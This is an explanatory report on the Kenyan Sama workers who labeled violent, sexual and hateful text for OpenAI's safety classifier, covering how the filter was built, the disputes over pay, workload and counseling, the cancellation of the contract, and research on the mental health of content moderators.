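# Karen Hao's Wall Street Journal reporting on the Kenyan workers who labeled text for ChatGPT's safety filter

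## What the workers in Nairobi were hired to do, 2021 to 2022

In July 2023 the Wall Street Journal published "Cleaning Up ChatGPT Takes Heavy Toll on Human Workers", by Karen Hao and Deepa Seetharaman. It described low-paid workers in Kenya who read and sorted texts about violence, self-harm and rape so that chatbots would not show such material to the public. Workers spoke of trauma. The article drew notice because it conflicted with many people's hopes at the time for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In South Korea, The Asia Business Daily's *Worst Experience... Trauma from Grotesque Content, Another Harm of AI Popularity* presented the trauma as a new downside of a technology meant to make work more efficient.

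From November 2021 to March 2022, employees of Sama, an outsourcing company with offices in Nairobi, labeled text for OpenAI. They read passages and assigned each one to a category, so that a computer model could learn the categories from many examples. That model was a safety filter, also called a content classifier, which is a separate AI model that checks text for prohibited content before it reaches the user. ChatGPT did not yet exist. OpenAI released it in November 2022, eight months after the labeling stopped, and the workers never moderated its users' conversations. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) broke the story in Time magazine in January 2023. Hao's recorded interviews with three of the workers came out on July 11 in *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), an episode of The Wall Street Journal's podcast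 The Journal.

### Why OpenAI wanted a separate filter

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, and it can then produce text of every kind in its training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, including abusive text. The training rewards a good prediction of a hateful forum post as much as a good prediction of a recipe. Perrigo estimated that a team of hundreds would have needed decades to go through the text by hand and clean it before training.

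Other companies have released chatbots without adequate protection. Hao's examples are Microsoft's Tay (2016), the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda (2021) and Meta's BlenderBot 3 (2022), which all produced hateful or racist remarks soon after launch. BlenderBot 3 came out after the Nairobi work had ended, so it illustrates the risk but does not explain OpenAI's decision.

OpenAI's remedy followed the practice of social media companies such as Facebook, which had trained models on labeled examples to detect hate speech. Such a classifier scores a passage for each type of prohibited content, and other software can then block passages that score too high. Developers can also use it to remove abusive passages from the training text of later models. OpenAI told Perrigo that the Sama workers had contributed to a detection tool. TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* instead describes the Nairobi work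 as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a different method in which people's judgments of a chatbot's answers are used to train the chatbot itself.

### How OpenAI built the filter

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, by Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), gives the fullest account of the method. It begins with the categories, since people cannot label text consistently until these are defined. There are five categories, and three have levels of severity.

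| Category | What the filter should catch | What it should let through |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | S3: involves minors; S2: acts that could be illegal in real life; S1: erotic, with nothing illegal | S0: medical, educational or otherwise non-erotic |
| Hateful content | H2: threats or calls for violence; H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | H0: neutral mentions of a group; hateful words quoted for comment |
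| Violence | V2: extremely graphic; V1: threats, or support for violence | V0: neutral depictions in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic description or support | No separate level |
| Harassment | Text that may torment or annoy real individuals, or make harassment likelier | No separate level |

The filter gives each passage eight scores, one for each category and one for each of the levels S3, H2 and V2. The levels also reduced disagreement among the labelers by giving them finer distinctions to choose from.

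With its customers' consent, OpenAI then chose passages to label from the text they were sending to its models. Public collections of abusive text consisted mostly of short items from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, and filters trained on them did badly on the customers' longer texts. Suppose the traffic from a customer's tool for writing dialogue includes the line "Touch my bike again and I'll punch you." OpenAI draws a large random sample of traffic that includes the line, masks personal details, and runs the current version of the filter over the sample. The filter scores the line 0.52 for violence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

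OpenAI then selects passages for people to read. It picks some at random, to keep the training set close to ordinary traffic, and some because they score high in a category. It picks others because the filter scores them near 0.5, where its prediction is least certain and a human answer is most useful. The bike line is chosen for that last reason. Finally, OpenAI reweights the passages so that large groups of similar ones don't crowd out small groups. A group's weight grows with the square root of its size, so a group a hundred times larger counts ten times as much.

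Scoring the traffic first helps find abuse because the worst material is very rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts and threatening hate in 0.017%. At those rates, a labeler reading at random would need to read about 2.5 million prompts to find a thousand examples of self-harm, and nearly six million to find a thousand of threatening hate.

The researchers ran an experiment to measure how much the deliberate search helped. They started from 6,000 labeled public examples and ran three rounds, each time scoring 500,000 passages of traffic and choosing about 2,000 for labeling. They ran the whole process twice, choosing passages with the search strategy in one run and at random in the other. About 40% of the passages chosen by the search received at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. The share labeled as threatening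 hate was 22 times as high with the search.

At those rates, a labeler would find something objectionable in about one passage in thirty from a random queue and two in five from a searched queue. The experiment shows why labelers for such a filter read far more abuse than an ordinary user would ever produce or see, though it doesn't record what the workers in Nairobi received.

At the start, OpenAI could not find enough text for some categories by searching, because it had no filter to search with and there was hardly any public data on self-harm or extremely graphic violence. It had GPT-3 write the missing passages. Staff prepared templates with blanks for the subject, the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text (such as an online forum post), a word that had to appear and the standard of spelling, then filled the blanks at random. OpenAI used the resulting passages to train both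 the first filter and the labelers. Later, when a category still had too few cases, OpenAI showed GPT-3 real examples, asked for more like them, and sent the output for labeling.

The prompts used to generate text already stated what it should contain, so OpenAI tried using them to label the text without having anyone read it. The researchers generated twice as many passages as they had in their labeled set and took each label from the prompt. Adding these passages made the filter worse, so people still had to read machine-written text.

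### Labels, checks and retraining

The bike line clearly belongs under violence, level V1, because it is a threat but isn't graphic. But a passage can have several labels, and one labeler might add harassment where another would not. OpenAI held regular calibration sessions on such borderline passages and on cases where outside labelers and its own auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions with added examples and more precise definitions.

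To audit the labels, OpenAI picked ten passages in each category that labelers had marked as undesired and ten that the filter rated more than 50% likely to be undesired. It did not pick passages at random because about 97% of those are harmless, so a labeler who marked everything safe would agree with the auditor about 97% of the time while catching no harmful text. OpenAI compared the labelers' answers with the auditors' using the F-1 score, which falls both when people flag harmless text and when they miss harmful text. A low score in a category showed that labelers needed retraining on it.

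The researchers also checked the accumulated labels. They split the training set in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it had not seen. They flagged the passages where model and label disagreed and audited a portion of them. If more than 30% of that portion was mislabeled, they had every flagged passage labeled again.

The filter began as a small GPT model. OpenAI replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with eight small networks that each produce one score, and then trained the whole model on the labeled passages. The trained filter should score the bike line well above 0.5 for violence, along with threats that weren't in those passages, such as "Sit in my chair again and you'll get a black eye."

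The contribution of the labeled traffic is clearest for self-harm. Markov and colleagues scored filters from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding rare harmful passages without flagging harmless ones. A filter trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score only to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labeled passages from real traffic raised it to 0.621.

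OpenAI opened the filter to outside developers for free in August 2022 (*New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022). Only about 5% of its training samples were in languages other than English. A successor based on the later model GPT-4o also handles images and does better outside English (OpenAI, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*). This line of filters is still in use, and OpenAI's current developer documentation explains how to use one to score both the input and the output of GPT-6.2 Astra.

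### Why the work took judgment

Few readers would want the bike line blocked if one brother said it to another in a children's novel. Markov and colleagues make the same point with "I will kill you", which counts as violence under their categories but may be acceptable in fiction. Their levels for hateful content take context into account, so a slur quoted to criticize it is H0. One of their training examples warns that people who threaten to kill immigrants will go to jail. Its correct label is "not hateful", although it contains almost every word of the threat.

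A model that relies on single words gets such cases wrong. An early version of the filter scored the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence, because of how the words appeared in its training data. The labeler has to work out who is speaking, to whom, and whether the writer endorses what is said, because the words alone don't establish this. That requires reading the passage closely, which makes it hard for labelers to keep their distance from the content.

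The instructions did not always settle how to label a text. Perrigo describes documents from early March 2022 in which a Sama worker was labeling a piece of fan fiction. Its sexual encounter clearly began without consent, but one character's attitude later became ambiguous. The worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether the scene counted as sexual violence, and the documents contain no reply.

### Sama and its three teams

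Markov and colleagues do not name Sama or Kenya, but they mention "data vendors" in a passage on labelers' welfare and thank "data workers" in the acknowledgments for handling sensitive content. The Journal podcast links the paper to Nairobi by citing "an OpenAI research paper" when it explains that some of the passages labeled there came from people writing on the internet and some from AI systems. Richard Mathenge, who led a team at Sama, gave TheWrap an account that fits this link, recalling labels for child sexual abuse, erotic, illegal and nonsexual content that closely match the paper's S3, S1, S2 and S0.

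The match does not prove that the paper describes the daily work in Nairobi. OpenAI does not disclose its contractors and may have used others besides Sama. To Perrigo, much of the text sent to Sama seemed to come from the darkest parts of the internet, which sounds more like the paper's web data than its customer traffic. The accounts also conflict on the workers' welfare. Markov and colleagues state that counselors vetted the labelers, who knew the risks before they agreed and could withdraw at any time. In *It's destroyed me completely*, a Guardian article from August 2023, former workers said they had received no adequate warning.

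Leila Janah founded Sama in 2008 as a nonprofit, later known as Samasource, to give digital work to people shut out of the ordinary job market, a model called impact sourcing. It has since become a for-profit, venture-backed business that markets itself as an "ethical AI" company. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) tested that claim in *The poverty of ethical AI*, using 46 interviews and visits to three Sama centers in Kenya and Uganda. They found low pay, short contracts and constant pressure to meet targets. Workers also told them that Sama was among the better employers in its industry, and the paper cites a three-year randomized trial in which people who received training and a job with Sama earned 40% more on average than those who did not. The visits took place in spring 2023, a year after the OpenAI project, so they are evidence about Sama's general claim rather than about that contract.

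Fairwork (2025), the research project behind those visits, counted more than 3,000 Sama workers in Kenya and gave the company three out of ten for working conditions. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta (allAfrica, *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*).

The OpenAI project was a small part of this business. Perrigo counted around three dozen workers in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The podcast puts the number at about 50 and the Guardian at 51, and none of them explains the difference. Most of the workers were agents, the most junior labelers, who read the passages and chose the labels. Quality analysts, a grade above, checked the agents' work, so they had to read the material too. Team leaders such as Mathenge ran the groups.

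Some of the workers had come from much milder labeling projects. Mathenge had been marking people and vehicles in laser scans for self-driving cars, and when that project finished, Sama moved him to OpenAI's. Another team leader, whom the podcast transcript calls Bill Mullina, had supervised the labeling of traffic signs, trees and skies. At first the workers did not know that their new client was OpenAI. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers received a small fraction of that. Sama ended the contract early and delivered its last labels in March 2022.

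## What Time reported in January 2023, and the dispute over pay and workload

In February 2022 Time published *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, Perrigo's report on Sama's work for Facebook. Nearly 200 people in Nairobi reviewed violent and sexual posts, some for as little as $1.50 an hour. According to *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review, Perrigo learned only after the report came out that OpenAI had also been a Sama client. Perrigo was still working on the second story, about OpenAI, when the company released ChatGPT. In the interview, Perrigo thought OpenAI was right to build the filter but objected to how Sama had handled the work.

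For the second story, published on January 18, 2023, Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips. He also interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project and who stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods. All four described lasting psychological harm. The evidence is stronger for the contracts, the service fee and the image pilot, which appear in the documents, than for the basic salary and the daily workload, which three of the employees described.

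### The fee and the wages

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three text-labeling contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, with a service fee of $12.50 an hour. 60 Minutes also saw documents with this rate, which CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* describes as per worker. Sama gave the same figure in its reply to Perrigo, so the fee is not in dispute.

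Three employees told Perrigo that agents earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, about $170. Agents also got a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission if they met targets for accuracy and speed. Perrigo put an agent's take-home pay at $1.32 an hour or slightly more, and up to $1.44 for those who beat all their targets. A quality analyst who met every target could take home $2 an hour.

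Salary and bonus together come to about $240 a month. Before tax and commission, that is $1.33 an hour if a worker does 20 nine-hour shifts a month and $1.21 for 22 shifts, so Perrigo's lower figure is plausible and, if anything, slightly high. Without the bonus, the salary is 94 cents an hour over 20 shifts, which may be why Mathenge, the team leader, told TheWrap that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour and sometimes less.

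Sama gave Perrigo a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and declined to say which jobs paid near the top. The Guardian's *It's destroyed me completely* repeats this range and credits it to Sama. The Wall Street Journal's podcast gives $1.50 to $3.75, which looks like the same range rounded, so neither the article nor the podcast is independent evidence for it. The Journal's blurb for the episode mentions wages of "just two to three dollars an hour", which is more than any agent earned, according to Perrigo.

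The two sides' lowest hourly figures differ by only 14 cents, and the exchange rate may explain most of that gap. Perrigo converted 21,000 shillings into $170, a rate of about 124 shillings to the dollar. In February 2022, while the labelers were still working, Time had used a rate of about 114. If Perrigo converted the hourly pay at the later rate, the agent's $1.32 would have been about $1.43 at the earlier one.

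The top of Sama's range is harder to explain. At $3.74 an hour, a worker would take home about $670 for a month of twenty shifts. Yet within two days of the article, Sama told the news site Quartz that it paid between 26,600 and 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323) a month, according to a statement quoted in BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). That is $1.17 to $1.79 an hour, and even the $70 bonus would raise the top rate to only $2.18. Perhaps the $3.74 figure includes team leaders or overtime.

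| Source | Whose pay | Dollars an hour | Fee as a multiple of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo | Agents | 1.32 to 1.44, after tax | 8.7 to 9.5 |
| Perrigo | Quality analysts | Up to 2.00, after tax | 6.3 or more |
| Sama, to Perrigo | Jobs not specified | 1.46 to 3.74, after tax | 3.3 to 8.6 |
| Sama, to Quartz | Jobs not specified | 1.17 to 1.79, from monthly pay over twenty shifts | 7.0 to 10.7 |
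| Mathenge, in TheWrap | Mathenge and colleagues | About 1.00, sometimes less | 12.5 or more |
| CBS News | Kenyan data workers in general | 1.50 to 2.00, before tax | 6.3 to 8.3 |

OpenAI paid Sama between 6 and 9.5 times what a worker took home, according to Perrigo's figures, or between 3 and 8.5 times, according to the figures Sama gave him. The lowest-paid workers received less than an eighth of the fee on either account.

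Sama's spokesperson told Perrigo that the $12.50 an hour covered all the project's costs, including infrastructure and the pay and benefits of the labelers, their quality analysts and their team leaders. As an illustration with invented staffing numbers, suppose a team has ten agents taking home $1.44 an hour, two quality analysts on $2 and a leader on $3.74, and Sama bills only for the agents' hours. The team's combined take-home pay is $22.14 an hour, or $2.21 for each hour billed. The remaining $10.29 would have to cover taxes, benefits, computers, the office, senior management and any profit. Sama gave Perrigo no breakdown, so the size of the profit is unknown.

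OpenAI said Sama was responsible for paying the workers. It later told TheWrap that it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour, and in July 2023 it told The Wall Street Journal that it had not known how little of the fee reached them. A buyer could hardly expect the whole fee to reach the workers, since an outsourcing company pays for its offices and managers out of the same money, but OpenAI may not have known how small the workers' share was.

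### Minimum wage and living wage

Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so Perrigo compared the labelers with receptionists in Nairobi, whose legal minimum at the time was $1.52 an hour. An agent on $1.32 took home 13% less than that, and an agent on $1.44 about 5% less. The lowest figure Sama gave, $1.46, is 4% below the receptionists' minimum, while a quality analyst on $2 was 32% above it. The comparison somewhat understates the labelers' relative pay, because a legal minimum normally applies before tax and their pay is given after tax.

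Sama told Quartz that its pay was more than double the Kenyan minimum wage and "well above the living wage". It also claimed to pay nearly double what other content moderation firms in East Africa paid and to provide full benefits and a pension, according to Condia's *Kenyan content moderators behind ChatGPT ask Parliament to probe Open AI*. If 26,600 shillings is more than double the minimum, the minimum is under 13,300 shillings a month, or about 60 cents an hour, so Sama was evidently using a much lower figure than the minimum wage for a receptionist.

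Sama had defended its pay in similar terms in February 2022, when it told Time that its Facebook moderators earned triple the minimum wage and that an earlier audit had found they earned double the living wage. Sama's *What TIME got wrong* (2022) called the article misleading and pointed out that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had validated the company's model. A study by three MIT researchers did find that average pay at Sama, including benefits, was about 2.5 times the minimum wage. Workers told Time that the pay covered basic living costs but left them nothing to save.

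The claim about the living wage has held up less well. A living wage is an estimate of what workers and their dependents need for a basic but decent standard of living. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) found that Sama treated its living-wage figure as a guideline and that actual pay could fall substantially below it. Sama then agreed to pay everyone at least a living wage from September 2023, which meant raises of up to 15% for about 4,000 workers. These raises would not have been necessary if everyone had been paid well above a living wage in January. In its 2025 follow-up, Fairwork found that Sama's formula left out the cost of food for workers' dependents. Sama had just raised its lowest Kenyan salary to 30,805 shillings a month, which was still below independent estimates of a living wage.

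Together, the two studies are a good reason not to rely on Sama's word alone about what a living wage was for an agent in Nairobi in early 2022, though neither establishes the figure.

### How many passages a day

The accounts of the workload differ by a factor of ten. The times below assume a nine-hour shift with no breaks.

| Source | Passages a day | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Sama, to Perrigo | 70 | 7 minutes 43 seconds |
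| Three employees, to Perrigo | 150 to 250 | 3 minutes 36 seconds to 2 minutes 10 seconds |
| Mophat Okinyi, in *It's destroyed me completely* | Up to 700 | 46 seconds |

How many passages a worker could read in a day depends on their length, which Perrigo puts at about 100 to well over 1,000 words. At 240 words a minute, a 100-word passage takes 25 seconds and a 1,000-word passage takes more than four minutes. A worker could therefore read 700 short passages in about five hours, but 250 long ones would take more than 17. According to The Wall Street Journal's podcast, the first passages were no more than two sentences long and later ones ran to five or six paragraphs. Okinyi's figure of 700 is therefore believable for a busy day early in the project. He was also a quality analyst, checking passages that agents had already labeled.

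Sama's account is harder to reconcile with that of the three employees, because both concern the target the company set for its labelers. Both accounts could be right only if the target changed during the project or differed between teams.

The contract money allows a rough check of the workload figures. OpenAI told Perrigo that the contracts were worth "about $150,000 over the course of the partnership", less than the agreed $200,000 because they ended early. At $12.50 an hour, $150,000 buys 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. Workers would have labeled about 93,000 passages in that time at Sama's figure of 70 a shift, or 200,000 to 333,000 at the employees' figures of 150 to 250. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, which fits Sama's figure better. But this is weak evidence, because labeling projects often have several people label the same passage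 to compare their answers. If three people labeled each passage, the employees' figures would imply only 67,000 to 111,000 separate passages.

Better evidence should exist, because labeling software usually logs who opened each passage and when they submitted a label, and Sama must have counted the work to pay commission for speed. Those logs, the word counts of the batches, and the written daily targets would together settle the question. The targets would have to come from Sama, since OpenAI told Perrigo that it had issued none.

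### How the contract ended

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot project for OpenAI that was separate from the text labeling and apparently unrelated to ChatGPT. Sama was to collect sexual and violent images, some of them illegal under US law, and deliver them to OpenAI. OpenAI called labeling harmful images "a necessary step" in making its tools safer, but did not otherwise tell Perrigo what the images were for.

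According to a billing document that Perrigo reviewed, Sama delivered a sample batch of 1,400 images and OpenAI paid $787.50 for them, or about 56 cents an image. The total is also exactly 63 hours at $12.50, so Sama may have charged its usual hourly rate. The document lists some images as C4, OpenAI's internal label for child sexual abuse. Other labels cover rape, sexual slavery, bestiality and graphic violence.

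The companies disagree about how the C4 category came to be included. Sama told Perrigo that its agreement with OpenAI did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories only after the work had begun. Sama's East African staff alerted executives, who stopped the pilot at once and gave notice that they would cancel all the other OpenAI projects. Sama also dismissed employees who had not vetted the request properly.

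OpenAI called the attempt to collect C4 material a miscommunication. It said that it had never intended anyone to collect such material and that it told Sama so as soon as it heard of the attempt. OpenAI first confirmed that the batch included C4 images, then said in a second statement that it had not opened the images and so could not confirm this. The first statement probably just repeated the labels on the batch. The billing document does not establish who asked for the category or what the images depict. The additional instructions might, but Perrigo's article includes only Sama's description of them.

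Four employees told Perrigo that their managers had given them a different explanation, which was that Sama was dropping OpenAI because of *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, published on February 14. Three days later, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior executives on Slack: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." The message shows that Sama had decided by February 17, but the line Perrigo quotes doesn't include a reason.

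Other internal messages show that Sama was losing business because of the Facebook report. A subsidiary of the airline Lufthansa asked Sama to remove all trace of their dealings from its website, then stopped working with Sama. About two weeks after the report, Sama also announced a raise for its Facebook moderators. Perrigo (2022) reported in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise* that the raise was 20,000 shillings a month, which brought the lowest-paid moderators to about $2.20 an hour after tax.

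Both explanations may well be true. The image pilot gave Sama an obvious reason to stop collecting images, but it doesn't fully explain why Sama also gave up three text contracts eight months early. Bad publicity about disturbing work in the same office would help explain that.

The companies' later statements make the reason for the cancellation less clear. Sama told The Wall Street Journal that it had canceled over a dispute about a related project, which agrees with what it told Perrigo. A few weeks later, in *It's destroyed me completely*, Sama said it had canceled to concentrate on labeling for computer vision. That is close to the reason it gave in January 2023 for leaving content moderation, a decision that ended a $3.9 million Facebook contract and eliminated about 200 jobs. OpenAI told TheWrap that it had asked Sama about working conditions and that Sama had replied that it was leaving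 content moderation. That explanation does not fit well with a cancellation in February 2022, because Sama kept moderating for Facebook for another year.

Many of the workers did not welcome the cancellation. In late February, Sama's human resources staff told them at a meeting that the company did not want to expose its employees to such content again. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one of them told Perrigo. Sama moved most of them to lower-paying projects without the $70 explicit-content bonus, and the rest lost their jobs. Losing the bonus cut the pay of an agent on the basic salary by 29%. Sama told the Guardian that it had given full notice and offered everyone a place on another project. Mathenge recalled in *It's destroyed me completely* that "we were left without an income" while still coping with serious trauma.

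## What the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2023

The four employees in Perrigo's article were anonymous, but on July 11, 2023, three former workers on the project, Alex Kairu, Bill Mulinya and Mophat Okinyi, spoke by name in an episode of The Wall Street Journal's podcast. The transcript misspells all three names. Annie Minoff produced and narrated the episode, using interviews Hao had recorded in Kenya earlier that year. Hao explains that tech companies send such work to Kenya because wages are low, unemployment is high, and many educated Kenyans speak English, a legacy of colonization.

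The article by Hao and Seetharaman followed about two weeks later. The details here come from published summaries of it. Its subheading, which Techworker Community Africa's *Recent Highlights & Global Press* reproduces, attributes the claim of trauma to the contractors. The Asia Business Daily places the Nairobi project within a much larger business. Companies were spending an estimated tens of millions of dollars a year on human feedback for AI, and OpenAI said it had more than 1,000 people giving such feedback.

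### What the four men described

Kairu joined Sama in May 2021. His job appears in the transcript as "culture analyst", perhaps a mishearing of "quality analyst". He recalled that Sama had promised him skills, training and a career. When the OpenAI work arrived that November, he joined the team for violent content. At first he didn't know who the client was or where the texts came from. He read about stabbings and suicides, and called it his worst experience at any company.

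Kairu, who had been sociable, told The Wall Street Journal that he grew afraid of people and of the dark. If he saw someone holding a fork or a razor blade, he pictured people cutting themselves. He asked his brother, who lived with him and his wife, to keep him company before he went to sleep, because he expected to start screaming. After the contract ended, Sama offered him work labeling pictures of cars. He said in *It's destroyed me completely* that his mental health was getting worse by then, and that he wished someone had asked what he was going through.

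Mulinya had answered a LinkedIn advertisement for a team leader and also knew little about the project beforehand. His team sorted sexual passages into subcategories, such as whether a text described incest, and he could not read them without picturing the events. The podcast reports that all three men were still struggling in 2023, but it does not mention any specific symptoms for Mulinya or describe his life at home.

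Okinyi's account is the most detailed. He was a quality analyst on the sexual content team, where he read passages about rape, incest and child abuse. Around the time the project began, he fell in love with a neighbor. He married her within a few months and treated her young daughter as his own. He didn't tell his wife what he was reading, because he was afraid it would scare her. But seeing the girl brought the passages back, so he began to keep his distance from her. He also stopped feeling anything for his wife.

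One day Okinyi's wife texted to ask him to bring home fish for dinner. He bought three pieces, one for each of them, and came home to find that she and the girl had left with all their things. He remembered that when he asked why, she said, "You are not the man I married." She declined The Wall Street Journal's request for comment. According to *It's destroyed me completely*, she was pregnant at the time, and Okinyi had also begun to suspect the people around him after reading about rapists.

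He remained proud of helping to make ChatGPT safe, but he told Hao that he kept asking himself, "Was my input worth what I received in return?"

Okinyi and his team leader, Richard Mathenge, had already spoken publicly by then. *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, 2023), published on May 19, included their accounts, and TheWrap also ran it. Okinyi reported insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and said that his wife had left him. Mathenge talked more about his team than about himself. He led it nine hours a day, five days a week, and watched people withdraw and lose interest in coming to work. He refused to describe some passages because they were so offensive.

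Mathenge had not weighed the risks before starting, because any job during the pandemic was "a blessing in itself". He too was proud of the result. He recalled in *It's destroyed me completely* that his team sat in a secluded part of the office and ended each day with a group call where they told one another about the worst things they had read.

### The dispute over counseling

Sama provided counselors, but the workers mostly complain that the sessions were rare or useless. Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that after eight hours of reading he would get 30 minutes or an hour with someone who asked how his day had been or what his plans were. Mathenge told TheWrap that his counselor asked his name and how he found the work, and was plainly not qualified. All four of Perrigo's sources called the sessions unhelpful and said the pressure to be productive made them rare. Two said they could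 attend only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests to see a counselor alone.

The four named men made a stronger claim in the petition they sent to Kenya's parliament that July. ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition* quotes their statement that "we were not afforded psychosocial support" at any time during the contract. This is hard to reconcile with what Okinyi and Mathenge said about the sessions, unless the petitioners meant that the sessions did not count as support.

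Sama told Perrigo that it was "incorrect" that workers had only group sessions. It said they were entitled to both individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, whom they could reach at any time. It also told The Wall Street Journal that workers could use prayer and meditation rooms, and said in *It's destroyed me completely* that their medical benefits covered psychiatrists.

Much of this is compatible with the workers' complaints. A worker can be entitled to a session and still skip it to meet a target, and a licensed therapist may know little about this kind of work, which was Okinyi's complaint to the Guardian. "How was your day?" is a normal way to open a conversation with a client, so the question alone does not prove a counselor incompetent. The two sides do contradict each other about individual sessions. Appointment records would show how many took place, and Sama could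 confirm the counselors' licenses.

OpenAI had left mental health care to Sama. It told both Perrigo and, later, TheWrap that its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered wellness programs and one-to-one counseling, that workers could decline any task without penalty, that their exposure to explicit material was limited, and that those who handled it had special training. The word "previous" suggests that OpenAI no longer believed all of this, but OpenAI did not specify in the statement which parts were wrong. The workers' accounts cast most doubt on the limit and the training. Okinyi described spending whole working days on the explicit texts, and the petitioners said that nobody had properly warned them what the work would involve.

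### What Sama's leaders knew

Sama told The Wall Street Journal that its leadership had not known about the project's psychological impact on workers. In *Mophat Okinyi*, a later Time profile, Perrigo quotes a narrower denial, in which the company said that no "claims of mental health issues and/or family breakdowns" had reached it while the workers were still there.

The first statement fits badly with the reason Sama's human resources staff gave in late February 2022 for the cancellation. According to one of Perrigo's sources, they said it was to spare employees such content. This is a worker's recollection, and Time added the bracketed word "dangerous" to the quotation. Still, a company would have little reason to give that reason unless it thought the content could do harm. Sama was also paying the explicit-content bonus and had hired counselors, and Time had just published its report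 on Sama's Facebook moderators.

So Sama's leaders must have known that the work was risky, though they may not have known that particular people were falling ill. Okinyi hid the nature of the work even from his wife and may have been no more open with his managers. But Mathenge said in *It's destroyed me completely* that he tried to tell the wellness department what was happening to his team and found it "very non-committal". If he is right, someone at Sama heard about the problem, whether or not an executive did.

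### Did the work cause the harm?

The men's testimony is good evidence of what they read and how they felt, but it cannot show how they would have fared in another job. They were living through a pandemic on low pay, and Okinyi's marriage was only months old. None of the published accounts includes a medical record from before the project. The workers who talk to reporters may also be the ones who suffered most, and these four were campaigning for changes in the law. Some of them may also be among Perrigo's four anonymous sources, so a reader cannot count the two groups as eight different people.

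Some of the symptoms, however, closely match the material each worker labeled. Kairu, who labeled violence, began to imagine people cutting themselves, and Okinyi, who labeled sexual abuse, began to avoid a child. Money worries would not readily explain either reaction.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparison group. Psychologists at the University of Washington interviewed 19 content moderators in the Seattle area and 26 people in ordinary data labeling or technical support. The two groups were similar in age, education, income and hours, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the disturbing material. The moderators had much more severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. In a sample of 45, however, one or two cases can change that ratio substantially.

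Questionnaires may overstate how common PTSD is. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the threshold for probable PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. In a second sample, of 166 moderators recruited mainly from contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, 26% scored above the PTSD threshold and 48% above the one for depression. These moderators resemble the Nairobi workers more closely in pay and employment, but they answered only the questionnaires, and there was no comparison group.

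*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 moderators at one international company, about 80% of its moderation staff. A response that high makes it less likely that only the most distressed people took part. About a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing content daily scored nearly five points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than monthly. But respondents judged for themselves what was distressing, so people who were already unwell may have reported more of it. Of the 89 who had moved into moderation from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved.

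They also found mixed results for counseling. People who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but no less general distress. People who worried about confidentiality did worse on every measure. Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators who had told fewer people about their job had more severe PTSD and depression symptoms. Okinyi's silence at home fits that pattern, though illness could just as easily lead to silence.

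Both studies cover people who see images and video as well as text, and neither separates out the effects of reading text. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper on people who provoke AI models into producing harmful material, also relies on evidence from content moderators. In an interview with CJR, Perrigo recalled not seeing at first how text could traumatize anyone, after years of talking to moderators who watched videos. A source explained that over weeks and months the reading "seeps into your brain".

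This is plausible because Gauthier and colleagues found that, among the international moderators who had been through a traumatic event, those who tended to think in vivid mental images had more severe PTSD symptoms. Readers have to picture a scene for themselves, and Okinyi and Mulinya said they could not stop doing so. The research therefore supports the men's claim that such work can injure people. It does not provide a reliable estimate of how many of the roughly 50 workers in Nairobi were injured, because their work differed from that of the moderators studied. They read text, spent more time on it each day than most of those moderators spent viewing disturbing content, and did the work for only five months.

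### The companies' replies in July

OpenAI responded to both the podcast and the petition by praising the workers. In a statement that ITWeb Africa printed at length, it called the labeling "challenging work" and its annotators' efforts "immensely valuable". It said that such work should be done "humanely and willingly", and that it had set and shared ethical and wellness standards for this purpose. It did not respond to the petition's claims of PTSD and depression.

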